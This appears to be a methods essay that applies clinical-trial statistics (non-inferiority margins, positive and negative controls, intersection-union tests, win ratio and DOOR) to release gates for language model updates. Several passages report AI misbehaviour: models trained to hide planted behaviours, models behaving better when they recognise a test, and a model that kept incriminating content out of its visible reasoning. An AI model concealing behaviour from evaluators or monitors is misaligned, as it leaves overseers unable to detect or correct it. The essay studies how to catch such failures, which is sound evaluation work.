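*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) gives the example of a new antibiotic compared with vancomycin where many patients have vancomycin-resistant bacteria. The two drugs could seem equally effective when neither works. Schumi and Wittes imagine a randomization error that gives half of each group the new drug and half the old one, which would hide any difference between the drugs. A similar fault in a release test might send half of the candidate's prompts to the current model, making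 a 3-point loss look like a 1.5-point loss.

### Antidepressants and the three-arm trial

Even effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials. In *Exploratory Analyses of Efficacy Data From Major Depressive Disorder Trials*, Khin, Chen and colleagues (2011) reviewed 81 antidepressant trials submitted to the FDA between 1983 and 2008. They included only drugs widely accepted as effective, at effective doses, yet the drug beat the placebo in only 53% of the trials (55% before 1995 and 50% from 1995 on). *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* reports a similar rate, with the FDA considering 53 of 105 trials positive.

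One difficulty is that patients on a placebo also improve a lot. In the US trials that Khin and colleagues reviewed, scores on a standard depression scale improved on average by 8.0 points with a placebo and 10.4 with a drug. Larger trials did not seem to succeed more often.

Suppose researchers compare a useless new antidepressant with an established one, in a trial where the established drug would not have beaten a placebo. The two groups will look alike, and the useless drug may well pass. The EMA therefore advises against non-inferiority trials without a placebo group in fields where assay sensitivity is doubtful.

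A three-arm trial adds a placebo group to the other two, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Established drug and placebo | Whether this trial could detect a drug that works |
| New drug and placebo | Whether the new drug works |
| New drug and established drug | Whether any loss is smaller than the margin |

If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the new drug's similarity to it means little. The EMA also expects the established drug's advantage over the placebo to be about as large as in earlier trials.

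### A control that does the harm

A release gate for sycophancy tests for a harm, so its control should be a sycophantic model. Similarly, ICH E10 recommends that a study meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect ordinarily include a treatment that does, called a positive control.

Drug companies routinely use a positive control when they test whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle. Too long an interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and regulators are concerned about increases of about 5 milliseconds. Under the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the control must lengthen the interval by a statistically significant amount, and the study must be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds.

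The usual control, the antibiotic moxifloxacin, typically adds 10 milliseconds or more, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*. The FDA warns that if a control's effect is too large, detecting it may not show that the study could detect a 5-millisecond effect. Researchers can then check the control at times when its effect is closer to 5 milliseconds. If the control has a much weaker effect than usual, the study may be impossible to interpret.

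For language models, the three arms are the current model, the candidate, and a positive control that is worse than the current model by about the margin. All three answer the same prompts, and the graders don't know which model wrote which reply. The developer then compares the candidate and the control each with the current model, using the same margin. AI researchers already use deliberately altered models to check their testing tools, but this three-arm release test is carried over from medicine.

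### Making a model 2 points worse

The most exact way to make a control is to plant sycophantic replies among the current model's own. If the current rate is 5% and the developer replaces a randomly chosen share s of the replies, then

control's rate = 5% + s × 95%

because 5% of the replaced replies were sycophantic already. For a rate of 7%, s is 2/95, or about 2.1%. In a test of 10,000 replies, the developer would replace about 211, of which about 11 would have been sycophantic anyway. The other replies should come from a fresh run of the current model. Reusing the replies from the current model's arm would remove the ordinary variation between runs and make the comparison unrealistically precise.

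The developer can also dilute a control that is much worse than the margin by mixing its replies with the current model's. Suppose the current model is sycophantic in 5% of its replies and a model told to flatter users is sycophantic in 45%. Using the flattering model's replies for 5% of the prompts, and the current model's for the rest, raises the rate by 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points. If the control were an old model that was sycophantic in 17% of its replies, the same increase would require using its replies for one prompt in six.

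| Control | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted replies | Whether the grader and the analysis detect a known number of bad replies | Whether the prompts would provoke such replies |
| Model told to flatter | Whether the prompts give a model room to flatter and the grader notices | Whether the test detects subtler flattery |
| Model fine-tuned to flatter | Whether the test detects a change in the model itself | Whether an accidental regression would look similar |
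| Rolled-back version | Whether the test detects a regression that really happened | Whether it detects a new kind |

Only planted replies give a known increase without a separate measurement, provided people have confirmed that each one is sycophantic. The developer has to measure how much worse the other controls are. People should grade a large sample for this, because using the test under examination would be circular. The FDA similarly wants a reasonably precise estimate of a control drug's usual effect when that effect is small.

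Detecting a large regression in a control is weak evidence that the test can detect a small one. The earlier grader catches only a fifth of sycophantic replies. If the developer uses the model that flatters in 45% of its replies as the control, without diluting it, this grader still measures a rise of 8 points, and the control fails the test as it should. But a candidate that is truly 2 points worse appears only 0.4 points worse, and with 2,500 replies per model it passes more than 99% of the time.

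Diluting the control sets the size of the increase but does not make the flattery subtler. A test whose grader recognizes only obvious praise would block the diluted control and still pass a candidate that flatters more subtly. The planted replies should include subtle examples, preferably taken from real failures.

### Experiments with planted behaviors

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested an automatic evaluation tool this way in *Bloom*. They instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviors and compared each with the same model without the instruction, using 50 simulated conversations per model. The tool distinguished the two for nine behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often, so the fault lay with the control, which was not really worse.

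The measured difference also depended on which model played the user. One planted behavior made the altered model much peppier as a conversation went on. The altered and unaltered models differed by about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points with the other simulated users. The tested models and the grader were the same, so a developer who had chosen GPT-5 to play the user could have missed a large change.

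These results show that the tool can detect big differences. With 50 conversations per model and a current rate of 5%, the standard error of the difference is more than 4 points, so the same design could not reliably detect a 2-point regression.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task: an automatic investigator had to discover a behavior without knowing what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and inventing citations. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from documents describing the behavior. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit to its behavior. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and the researchers repeated this 16 times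 for each combination of model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviors. A test that detects a behavior in a fine-tuned control may therefore miss the same behavior when it arises another way.

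Fine-tuning can also introduce faults that make a control easy to spot. An error in the training data caused some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models to write the user's next message as well as their own, and the researchers had to retrain them. In *your model organisms might be fried*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested several sets of models with planted behaviors and found that most followed instructions less well than the originals. Some also leaked their training data. Smaller AuditBench models mentioned the fictional name or developer used in their training in 15.2% of 18,584 texts, though their instructions included neither.

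One commenter on the post thought "fried" was too strong, but agreed that the planted behaviors were more conspicuous than ideal for testing audits. Another group reported that a tool exploiting such leaks raised the average detection rate on AuditBench to 73%. We can infer little from this about real updates, because they would probably not leak in this way. For a release gate, the developer should check that graders flag a fine-tuned control for its sycophancy rather than an unrelated defect.

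### Comparing the current model with itself

The developer also needs a negative control to check whether the test raises false alarms, which a positive control cannot show. The negative control is a second run of the current model, labeled and processed as if it were a candidate. The true difference is zero, so any consistent difference must come from the test.

With 2,500 replies per model and a 2-point margin, the negative control should pass about 90% of the time, so about two of 20 independent runs should fail. Eight failures would suggest that the results vary more than the sample-size formula assumes, perhaps because many prompts share a template. The difference measured in a single run would be accurate to within about 1.2 points, but the average over 20 runs would be accurate to within about 0.3 points, enough to reveal a half-point bias.

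Grading the same replies again helps show how much of the variation in scores comes from the grader. Gupta and colleagues had several models grade each of 50 conversations five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Gupta and colleagues also reran the conversations, and the scores varied most in scenarios that only sometimes provoked the behavior.

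A negative control needs a positive control alongside it, because a grader that never flags anything would pass the negative control with a difference of zero in every run.

### What makes a test insensitive

A saturated test leaves the candidate little room to do worse. If the current model already flatters users on 99% of a set of hard prompts, no candidate can be 2 points worse on that set.

Prompts that give the model no opportunity to misbehave also dilute a regression, as in the earlier example of average tone scores. Some behaviors appear only with a very particular prompt. One group of AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. *toward a public science of model behavior* recommends basing test settings on real or expected use and making them as realistic as possible.

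A test with good prompts may still not measure the behavior. A control model that flatters users would probably have passed OpenAI's offline evaluations in April 2025, since none of the ones OpenAI used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy. Weak graders also shrink measured differences, as the previous section showed. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which can hide a regression that users will encounter.

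### When the positive control passes

If the positive control passes, the developer cannot count the candidate as non-inferior, because the same test has just passed a model known to be worse by the margin. The developer should find and correct the fault, then run all three models again on new prompts. If the faulty test showed that the candidate was worse than the margin allows, the developer should still take that result seriously.

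A sound test will pass a control that is worse by exactly the margin 2.5% of the time, so about one verdict in 40 will be void by chance. The developer should accept this rate and not rerun the control alone until it fails.

Blocking the control does not prove that the test is sensitive, because a test with very few prompts would block the control and nearly every candidate. Moderate faults in the test can also go unnoticed. With 2,500 replies per model and the earlier grader (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity), the control passes only about 9% of the time, so the rule would usually not detect the grader's errors.

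The developer should therefore also require the control to be measurably worse than the current model, as in QT studies. With 2,500 replies per model, the control meets this requirement about 85% of the time with a perfect grader and 44% with the weaker one. If the control contains planted replies, the developer can also estimate the grader's sensitivity to that kind of reply by counting how many it caught. If it flagged 169 of 211, its sensitivity is probably between 74% and 85%.

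The EMA wants researchers to specify in the trial protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity. For a release test, that means choosing the control, its size and the result it must produce before seeing any data. In a three-arm drug trial, the placebo group can be smaller than the others, but a developer should not save money by running the positive control on fewer prompts. A smaller sample would widen the control's confidence interval, making the control more likely to fail even if the test could not detect a regression.

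## Requiring every behavior to pass at once

Almost every update makes some behavior worse. Even sound tests can show that a candidate flatters less, hallucinates more and sounds about the same. The strictest rule is to release a candidate only if it passes a separate non-inferiority test on every behavior. This protects users well, but with 20 behaviors it can block most candidates that have not changed at all.

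### Regressions reported in 2026

A single update can improve some behaviors and worsen others, as OpenAI's August safety report shows. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than ChatGPT's previous model and scored 15.6 points higher on a health test designed around clinicians' work. But it scored 6.6 points lower on self-harm in simulated conversations, the regression described earlier, which OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI released the model, which had shown no such regression with real users, and promised to keep monitoring it.

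OpenAI compared the two models on 21 safety scores, covering hard prompts, images, users under 18 and simulated conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on 14 of them, six by more than 2 points. It would have failed a test with a 2-point margin on every score, however many prompts OpenAI had used. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so 2 points may be too strict, but the model would also have failed a 5-point margin on three scores.

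A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its tests of harmful content. But Astra was harder to monitor, because it had more control over the reasoning it writes out before answering and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

Anthropic's releases were mixed too. Claude Opus 5 had the best results of any Claude model on the company's automated audit of misaligned behavior, but Anthropic found that it hallucinated factual claims slightly more than Opus 4.8. On the same audit, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 could therefore pass against Mythos 5 but fail against Opus 5, so the developer has to decide before the test which of them counts as the current model.

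### How far a narrow update spreads

It would be cheaper to test only the behaviors that an update is meant to change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates stay within their intended scope. In their method, the developer declares a "change envelope" before training, which is the set of prompts that the update is supposed to affect. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of this declaration, so it cannot quietly redraw the boundary later. Any changed decision outside the envelope counts as leakage:

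leakage = P(decision changes | prompt is outside the envelope)

The researchers used about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 medical questions. The update changed 22.1% of the model's decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on all other questions. Rerunning the unchanged model in different batches changed only 0.7% of decisions. Since most of the questions were not medical, only about a third of the changed decisions fell inside the envelope. Across the study's medical, legal and rule-based updates, that share ranged from about 7% to 36%.

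Most of this did not show up in average accuracy. The medical update raised accuracy on the other questions by 1.1 points, although 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong.

Another update taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. The answer options always appeared in the same order, so the model partly learned to prefer one answer letter to another, and its accuracy outside news classification fell by 10.5 points. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

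An update's purpose is therefore a poor guide to what it will change. Scores based on the declared scope or the training data were little better than guessing at predicting changes outside the envelope. A pilot run with a quarter of the training steps predicted them much better, so a developer could use one to help choose which behaviors to test.

Usama and Qadir can also certify without labels that leakage is below a chosen limit. DISCERN, described earlier, can skip labeling only when two models rarely disagree, so it can't do so for updates meant to change many answers. Usama and Qadir count only disagreements outside the envelope. If there are none, 451 prompts are enough to show that leakage is below 2%, with a 5% error rate.

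Ordinary updates changed too much unrelated behavior to receive a useful certificate. The researchers then added a training term that kept the new model's decisions close to the old one's on ordinary prompts. With this term, several kinds of update could be certified at a 5% limit using a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, though one of two models lost part of a small medical gain.

A certificate shows where a model changed but not whether the change was bad. It also does not work for open-ended chat, where rerunning an unchanged model in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies and no update received a certificate. Sycophancy and tone still need separate tests.

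### Real losses and chance

A candidate identical to the current model will also look worse on something. Suppose a developer tests 20 unchanged behaviors on independent samples. Each estimate is about as likely to look worse as better, so the chance that none looks worse is roughly one in a million. With 2,500 replies per model and a rate of 5% for each behavior, the largest apparent rise will typically be about 1.1 points. The chance of at least one "significant" regression at the 2.5% level is

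1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The same reasoning applies to the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. If nothing had changed and the scores were independent, at least 14 of the 21 scores would still fall about 9% of the time, so that count is weak evidence of a general decline. But the declines in three scores, those for gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm, were statistically significant. If OpenAI used the usual significance threshold, three or more significant declines would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

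Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, are harder to interpret. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 58% of cases and Mythos 5 in 54%, compared with 70% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a regression, but each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. If these are 95% margins from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 runs from 3 points better to 35 points worse.

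The scores alone could therefore reflect chance. Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall, partly because it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, advice that Anthropic describes as clinically contested. That review is stronger evidence of a regression than the scores.

By contrast, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 as comparable, even though the share of harmless replies to risky requests about disordered eating fell from 97.9% for Mythos 5 to 95.7% for Mythos 5.1. On the same assumptions, the loss was between 1.0 and 3.4 points. A margin fixed in advance would make such descriptions consistent.

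### The intersection-union test

The rule that a candidate must pass on every behavior is called an intersection-union test. Berger (1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, developed it for deciding whether a product meets several standards at once. For 20 behaviors, each with its own margin, the hypotheses are:

H₀: d₁ ≥ M₁ or d₂ ≥ M₂ or … or d₂₀ ≥ M₂₀

H₁: d₁ < M₁ and d₂ < M₂ and … and d₂₀ < M₂₀

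The null hypothesis is that at least one behavior has worsened by its margin or more. The developer tests each behavior at the usual 2.5% level and releases the candidate only if it passes all 20 tests.

Running so many tests might seem to require a correction, but this rule doesn't need one. Suppose the candidate's hallucination rate has risen by at least its margin. The candidate can pass the whole gate only if it passes the hallucination test, so

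P(passes all 20 tests) ≤ P(passes the hallucination test) ≤ 2.5%

The same argument applies whichever behavior exceeds its margin and however the results are correlated. If several behaviors exceed their margins, a false pass is usually even less likely. With two independent behaviors exactly at their margins, the chance of a false pass is at most 0.025², or one in 1,600.

Medical researchers follow the same principle. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* says that when a trial must show an effect on every primary outcome, researchers need not adjust the type I error rate but should consider how this requirement affects power and sample size.

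A correction is necessary when one success out of many tests is enough. If a developer announces an improvement whenever any of 20 behaviors is significantly better, an unchanged model has a 40% chance of producing a false announcement. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, here 2.5%, by the number of tests. Testing each behavior at the resulting 0.125% level keeps the overall chance of a false announcement at or below 2.5%.

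The same correction can harm users if the developer blocks a candidate only when some behavior is significantly worse. Without the correction, this rule would block an unchanged model 40% of the time. The correction would lower that to at most 2.5%, but more real regressions would go undetected. With 2,500 replies per model, the chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 7% would fall from about 85% to 48%. Each added behavior would make regressions in the others harder to detect.

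If a candidate fails the intersection-union test, its developer may still want to report which behaviors passed. Each pass is a separate claim, so the developer must correct for multiple comparisons if it wants to limit the chance that any of these claims is false.

### The cost in sample size

Requiring every test to pass controls false passes but causes more false blocks. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 12% chance of passing all of them (0.9²⁰). Raising the overall chance back to 90% requires about 99.5% power for each test, which takes about 1.9 times as many replies. The table uses a current rate of 5% and a 2-point margin for every behavior.

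| Behaviors tested | Chance that an unchanged model passes with 2,500 replies per model for each behavior | Replies per model for each behavior to make that chance 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2,500 |
| 5 | 59% | 3,800 |
| 10 | 35% | 4,300 |
| 20 | 12% | 4,800 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5,500 |

As behaviors are added, the number of replies needed for each one grows slowly, but the total grows faster. If all 20 behaviors need separate prompts, the developer has to grade about 192,000 replies across the two models.

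Even 4,800 replies per behavior may be too few if the developer expects small losses. With that many, a candidate half a point worse on all 20 behaviors, well within every margin, would pass only about 15% of the time. It would need about 9,000 replies per behavior to have a 90% chance of passing.

### Correlated behaviors

The behaviors are rarely independent, especially if the developer grades the same replies for several of them. A reply that flatters a user may also contain a false claim, so a sample with more flattering replies than usual will tend to have more false claims too. The tests then tend to pass or fail together, which makes an unchanged model more likely to pass them all than if the behaviors were independent.

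Suppose each fault occurs in 5% of replies, and a reply with one fault has a 20% chance of having any other particular fault. The correlation between any two estimates is then about 0.16, and an unchanged model's chance of passing all 20 tests rises from 12% to about 25%. The chance would be 48% with a correlation of 0.5, 69% with 0.8, and 90% with perfect correlation, where all 20 tests would pass or fail together. A developer can estimate the correlations by testing the current model against itself many times.

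This correlation is in sampling error, but real changes in behavior can be linked in the opposite direction, as Anthropic suspected when Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic and more discouraging. When changes are linked this way, training that helps a candidate pass one test makes it more likely to fail another, and a larger sample only makes the failure easier to detect.

### Fewer gates and wider margins

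The simplest way to reduce false blocks is to gate fewer behaviors. Gating five instead of 20 raises an unchanged model's chance of passing to 59% with 2,500 replies per model. The developer can still measure the other 15 and investigate any large rise without automatically blocking the release. But the regression may occur in a behavior the developer left out, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025. The leakage that Usama and Qadir found suggests that such surprises are common.

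The developer can also set margins by severity. Suppose five severe behaviors keep a 2-point margin and 15 milder ones, such as an overly formal tone, get a 3-point margin. With 2,500 replies for each behavior, an unchanged model would then pass all 20 tests about 57% of the time. The wider margin is reasonable if users could accept a 3-point rise in the milder faults, but not if the developer chose it to make the test easier to pass. It also helps little with the most severe failures, which are often rare and need both strict margins and very large samples.

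### Better on one behavior and no worse on the rest

Some developers may want a candidate to be better on at least one behavior as well as non-inferior on the others. Users then get something in return for the small losses the margins allow. But the extra requirement makes passing harder. An update that only made the model cheaper to run would nearly always fail unless the developer counted lower cost as the improvement.

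The developer also needs to name the possible improvements in advance. If a gain on any of five behaviors would be enough, each superiority test should use a 0.5% error rate instead of 2.5%, because running five tests raises the chance that at least one shows a false gain.

A large gain still can't make up for a loss beyond the margin. The large fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's factual errors would not have offset its self-harm result. A developer that wants to allow such trade-offs needs a different rule, such as a composite verdict or a method that weighs losses against gains.

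Spotify uses a more detailed version of this rule for changes to its product. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, separate success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics, which it must not damage. A change passes if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is non-inferior. It must also pass checks for significant deterioration and for faults in the experiment.

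They show that the guardrails need no correction for false passes, but that each test needs a lower false-block rate. One simple method is to divide the overall rate among the tests. With one success metric and 19 guardrails, an overall false-block rate of 10% leaves 0.5% for each test. In the sycophancy example, a guardrail would then need about 4,900 replies per model, only slightly more than if the tests were assumed to be independent. Dividing the rate this way keeps the overall false-block rate within its limit however the tests are correlated.

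The deterioration check catches small but real losses. It would block the earlier candidate that gave 600 sycophantic replies in 10,000, which passed the non-inferiority test despite being measurably worse. With many metrics, the check needs a correction so that it doesn't block unchanged products by chance.

The method is harder to apply to chat models because someone has to grade the replies, while an A/B test can record clicks and other use automatically. The success metric also matters, since thumbs-up ratings could favor a flattering model.

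### Documented waivers

A developer can also let a named person waive a failure and release the candidate, if that person records the reasons. OpenAI's August release had several elements of such a waiver, including a published regression and a promise of monitoring, but the company did not say what results would lead it to withdraw the model.

Anthropic reduced some regressions by changing the system prompt in its app. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.7% of harmful requests without a system prompt, about 2.3 points lower than Fable 5, but that both models scored 99.5% with the app's prompt. Other companies that build products on the model don't get this protection unless they add similar instructions.

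Changing the system prompt also creates a new candidate, which should go through all the tests again. The app's prompt raised Fable 5.1's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. That was still lower than Fable 5's rate in the app, but a larger side effect could have made the candidate fail the gate.

Some faults remain after a waiver. Mythos 5 sometimes validated self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic found that the system prompt did little to change this. Anthropic said it would consider addressing the problem in training for future models, but Mythos 5.1 still had a similar tendency. A waiver should therefore include a deadline for fixing the fault and a consequence for missing it.

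Developers should report regressions where readers are likely to notice them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for reporting safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions. Listing failed tests and waivers at the front of each safety report would make them harder to overlook.

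The more serious objection is that waivers can become routine. If 20 tests block an unchanged model 88% of the time, managers will need waivers for most releases and will soon treat failures as false alarms. With enough replies for 90% overall power, an unchanged model would need a waiver only about 10% of the time.

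## Combining behaviors into one ranking: win ratio and desirability of outcome

When a candidate has to pass a separate test on every behavior, a large fall in factual errors can't make up for a small rise in flattery. Combining the behaviors into one result allows such trade-offs. Medical researchers have two well-developed ways to do this, the win ratio and desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR). Both rank outcomes by severity, so that a death takes priority over a milder problem, but a treatment can still win overall while causing more deaths.

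AI researchers do not seem to have used either method on language models, judging by a search of preprints from 2025 and 2026, so using them in a release test is a proposal by analogy. The nearest practice is the win rate, in which a grader picks the better of two replies to each prompt. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for example, looks for the prompts that show which model is better with the fewest judgments. A win rate doesn't record whether the losing reply was dangerous or merely curt.

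### How the win ratio works

Heart trials often count only the first bad event each patient has, whether a death or a hospital stay. In PARTNER, a trial of a heart valve procedure, 61 of the 144 deaths came after the patient had returned to the hospital, so a count of first events missed them.

The statistician Stuart Pocock and others introduced the win ratio in 2012 to deal with this problem. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, describe how it works:

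1. Rank the outcomes from worst to mildest, such as death, then hospitalization, then quality of life.
2. Pair every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group.
3. Compare each pair on the worst outcome. If one patient did better, record a win or a loss for the new treatment and stop.
4. If the two are tied, compare them on the next outcome. A pair still level after the last outcome is a tie.
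5. Divide the wins by the losses.

Researchers use two other summaries of the same comparisons. With W wins, L losses and T ties among N pairs,

win ratio = W / L

net benefit = (W − L) / N

win odds = (W + T/2) / (L + T/2)

TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device for repairing a leaking heart valve, shows what these summaries can hide. It assigned 350 patients to the device or to medical therapy alone, which gave 30,625 pairs. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists the wins and losses at each level.

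| Outcome | Wins for the device | Losses | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 | +0.8 |
| Hospitalization for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 | −3.0 |
| Large improvement in quality of life | 6,516 | 2,128 | +14.3 |
| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 | +12.1 |

The win ratio was 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.13, so the trial succeeded. But the benefit came almost entirely from quality of life. Patients rated this themselves and knew whether they had received the device, so some of the benefit may have been a placebo effect.

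### How DOOR works

Evans, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, developed their method for trials of antibiotic use. Researchers first place each patient's whole result on one ordered scale. A simple scale might run from "cured without side effects" through "cured with side effects" and "alive but not cured" to "dead". They then estimate the probability that a randomly chosen patient on the new treatment did better than a randomly chosen patient in the control group, counting half of the ties:

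DOOR probability = (W + T/2) / N

A DOOR probability of 50% means neither treatment has an overall advantage. For the same set of comparisons, the net benefit is twice the DOOR probability minus 1.

Putting the whole result on one scale accounts for whether benefits and harms occur together, which separate analyses miss. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical treatment that helps 50 of 100 patients and causes an equally important harm in 50. If the same 50 patients have both, nobody is better off overall, but if they are different patients, 50 benefit without harm. Separate tests of a language model miss this overlap too. If 5% of replies flatter the user and 5% contain a false claim, the share of replies with at least one fault could be anywhere from 5% to 10%.

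Hamasaki and colleagues also reanalyzed DORI-05, a trial of two antibiotics for serious urinary infections. Their scale ranked surviving patients by how many of three bad events they had, and ranked death as the worst outcome. About 70.3% of patients on doripenem survived with no bad events, compared with 67.6% on levofloxacin. The DOOR probability for doripenem was 51.0%, with a 95% interval from 47.6% to 54.3%, so neither drug was clearly better.

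That result combined two large differences. Doripenem reduced treatment failures from 30.2% to 21.7% but raised infectious complications from 1.3% to 6.1%. Letting these offset each other is fair if the two events are about equally bad, as clinicians in an earlier survey thought they were. Someone who considers complications much worse than treatment failures would interpret the trial differently.

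Combining outcomes can also reveal a benefit that separate tests miss. In a COVID-19 trial of remdesivir, deaths, ventilator use and serious side effects were all less common with the drug, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. The DOOR probability was 53.3%, with an interval from 50.8% to 55.9%, which excludes the 50% that would mean no difference.

### A contest over 1,000 prompts

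Suppose a developer applies these methods to an update and ranks four faults in this order: severe harm, factual error, sycophancy and bad tone. The current model and the candidate answer the same 1,000 prompts, and graders compare the two replies to each prompt.

Most trials compare every treated patient with every control patient. Ajufo and colleagues point out that this can pair a 40-year-old woman with a 70-year-old man. A developer can compare replies only within each prompt, which avoids pairing a reply about chest pain with one about a poem. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) provides tests and confidence intervals for such matched data.

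| Level | Candidate wins | Candidate losses | Prompts still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 5 | 15 | 980 |
| Factual error | 60 | 40 | 880 |
| Sycophancy | 50 | 70 | 760 |
| Tone | 330 | 230 | 200 |
| Total | 445 | 355 | 200 |

The win ratio is 445/355, or 1.25, with a 95% interval from about 1.09 to 1.44. The win odds are 1.20, the net benefit is 9 percentage points, and the DOOR-type probability is 0.545. The candidate is significantly better than the current model by all of these measures.

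The candidate also loses three times as often as it wins on severe harm. This hardly affects the total, because severe harm decides the comparison on only 20 prompts, while tone decides it on 560. Without tone, the candidate would have 115 wins and 125 losses, a win ratio of 0.92.

### Whether ranking protects against the worst outcomes

Ranking gives priority to severe harm only within a single prompt. If the candidate's reply is dangerous and the current model's is not, the candidate loses that prompt, however pleasant its tone. But when the developer adds up the results, that loss counts the same as any other, and a win on tone on another prompt cancels it. In a talk for the Society for Clinical Trials, Lokhnygina objected that the win ratio in general counts all wins equally, whichever outcome they come from.

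Suppose the candidate in the example also gave dangerous replies to 89 of the 200 prompts on which the models had tied. It would then lose on severe harm 104 times and win 5 times, but it would still have more wins than losses overall.

The same thing can happen with DOOR. Evans and colleagues used a version called RADAR to redesign SCOUT-CAP, a trial comparing 5 and 10 days of antibiotics for children with pneumonia. RADAR ranks patients by clinical outcome and breaks ties in favor of whoever took antibiotics for fewer days. Suppose treatment either works or fails, it fails in 5% of children on the long course and 10% on the short course, and every child on the short course takes fewer days of antibiotics. The short course then has a DOOR probability of about 90%, even though its failure rate is twice as high. SCOUT-CAP's actual scale had eight levels, which would leave fewer ties to break.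 But the trial's original non-inferiority design was meant to rule out this same 5-point rise in failures.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a large gain on a less important outcome could offset a loss on a more important one, and they recommend examining each component as well. Hamasaki and colleagues add that researchers can grade each category from 0 to 100 and compare average grades, so that a death counts for more than a side effect. This requires numerical weights for different harms, which rankings were meant to avoid.

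Defenders of the win ratio reply that the older composites are worse because they treat a death and a hospital stay as equally bad. Pocock and colleagues argue that if a drug only prevents milder events, the win ratio will rightly show a smaller effect than the older composites. They also recommend reporting the net benefit at every level so that readers can see which outcomes produced the wins.

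Pocock and colleagues are just as critical of some trials that used their own method. DAPA-MI tested the drug dapagliflozin in heart attack patients. When early data showed few deaths and hospitalizations, the investigators switched to a ranking with seven levels, including weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly significant, but weight loss contributed by far the most to it, and the original outcome of cardiovascular death or heart failure hospitalization showed no effect. Pocock and colleagues doubted that the analysis had captured a meaningful benefit.

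These replies are convincing for a medical trial, where doctors and regulators can read the results at each level before deciding what to do, but less so for a release gate that uses only the total. In the example, severe harm rises by 1 point under the candidate, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. A separate test of severe harm with a half-point margin would block the candidate, but the composite would let it through.

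### The order of the levels

A developer also has to defend the order, which may be difficult when two faults seem about equally bad. *Integrating Prioritized and Non-Prioritized Structures in Win Statistics* (2025) raises this problem for heart trials. The investigators in ATTRibute-CM, a trial of a drug for a rare heart disease, changed their minds about the ranking twice while the trial was running.

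Changing the order in which behaviors are ranked can reverse the result. Suppose the candidate also flatters the user more than the current model on all 60 prompts where it wins on factual accuracy. If sycophancy ranks above factual error, those 60 wins become losses. If nothing else changes, the candidate has 385 wins and 415 losses, and its net benefit falls from 9 points to −3.

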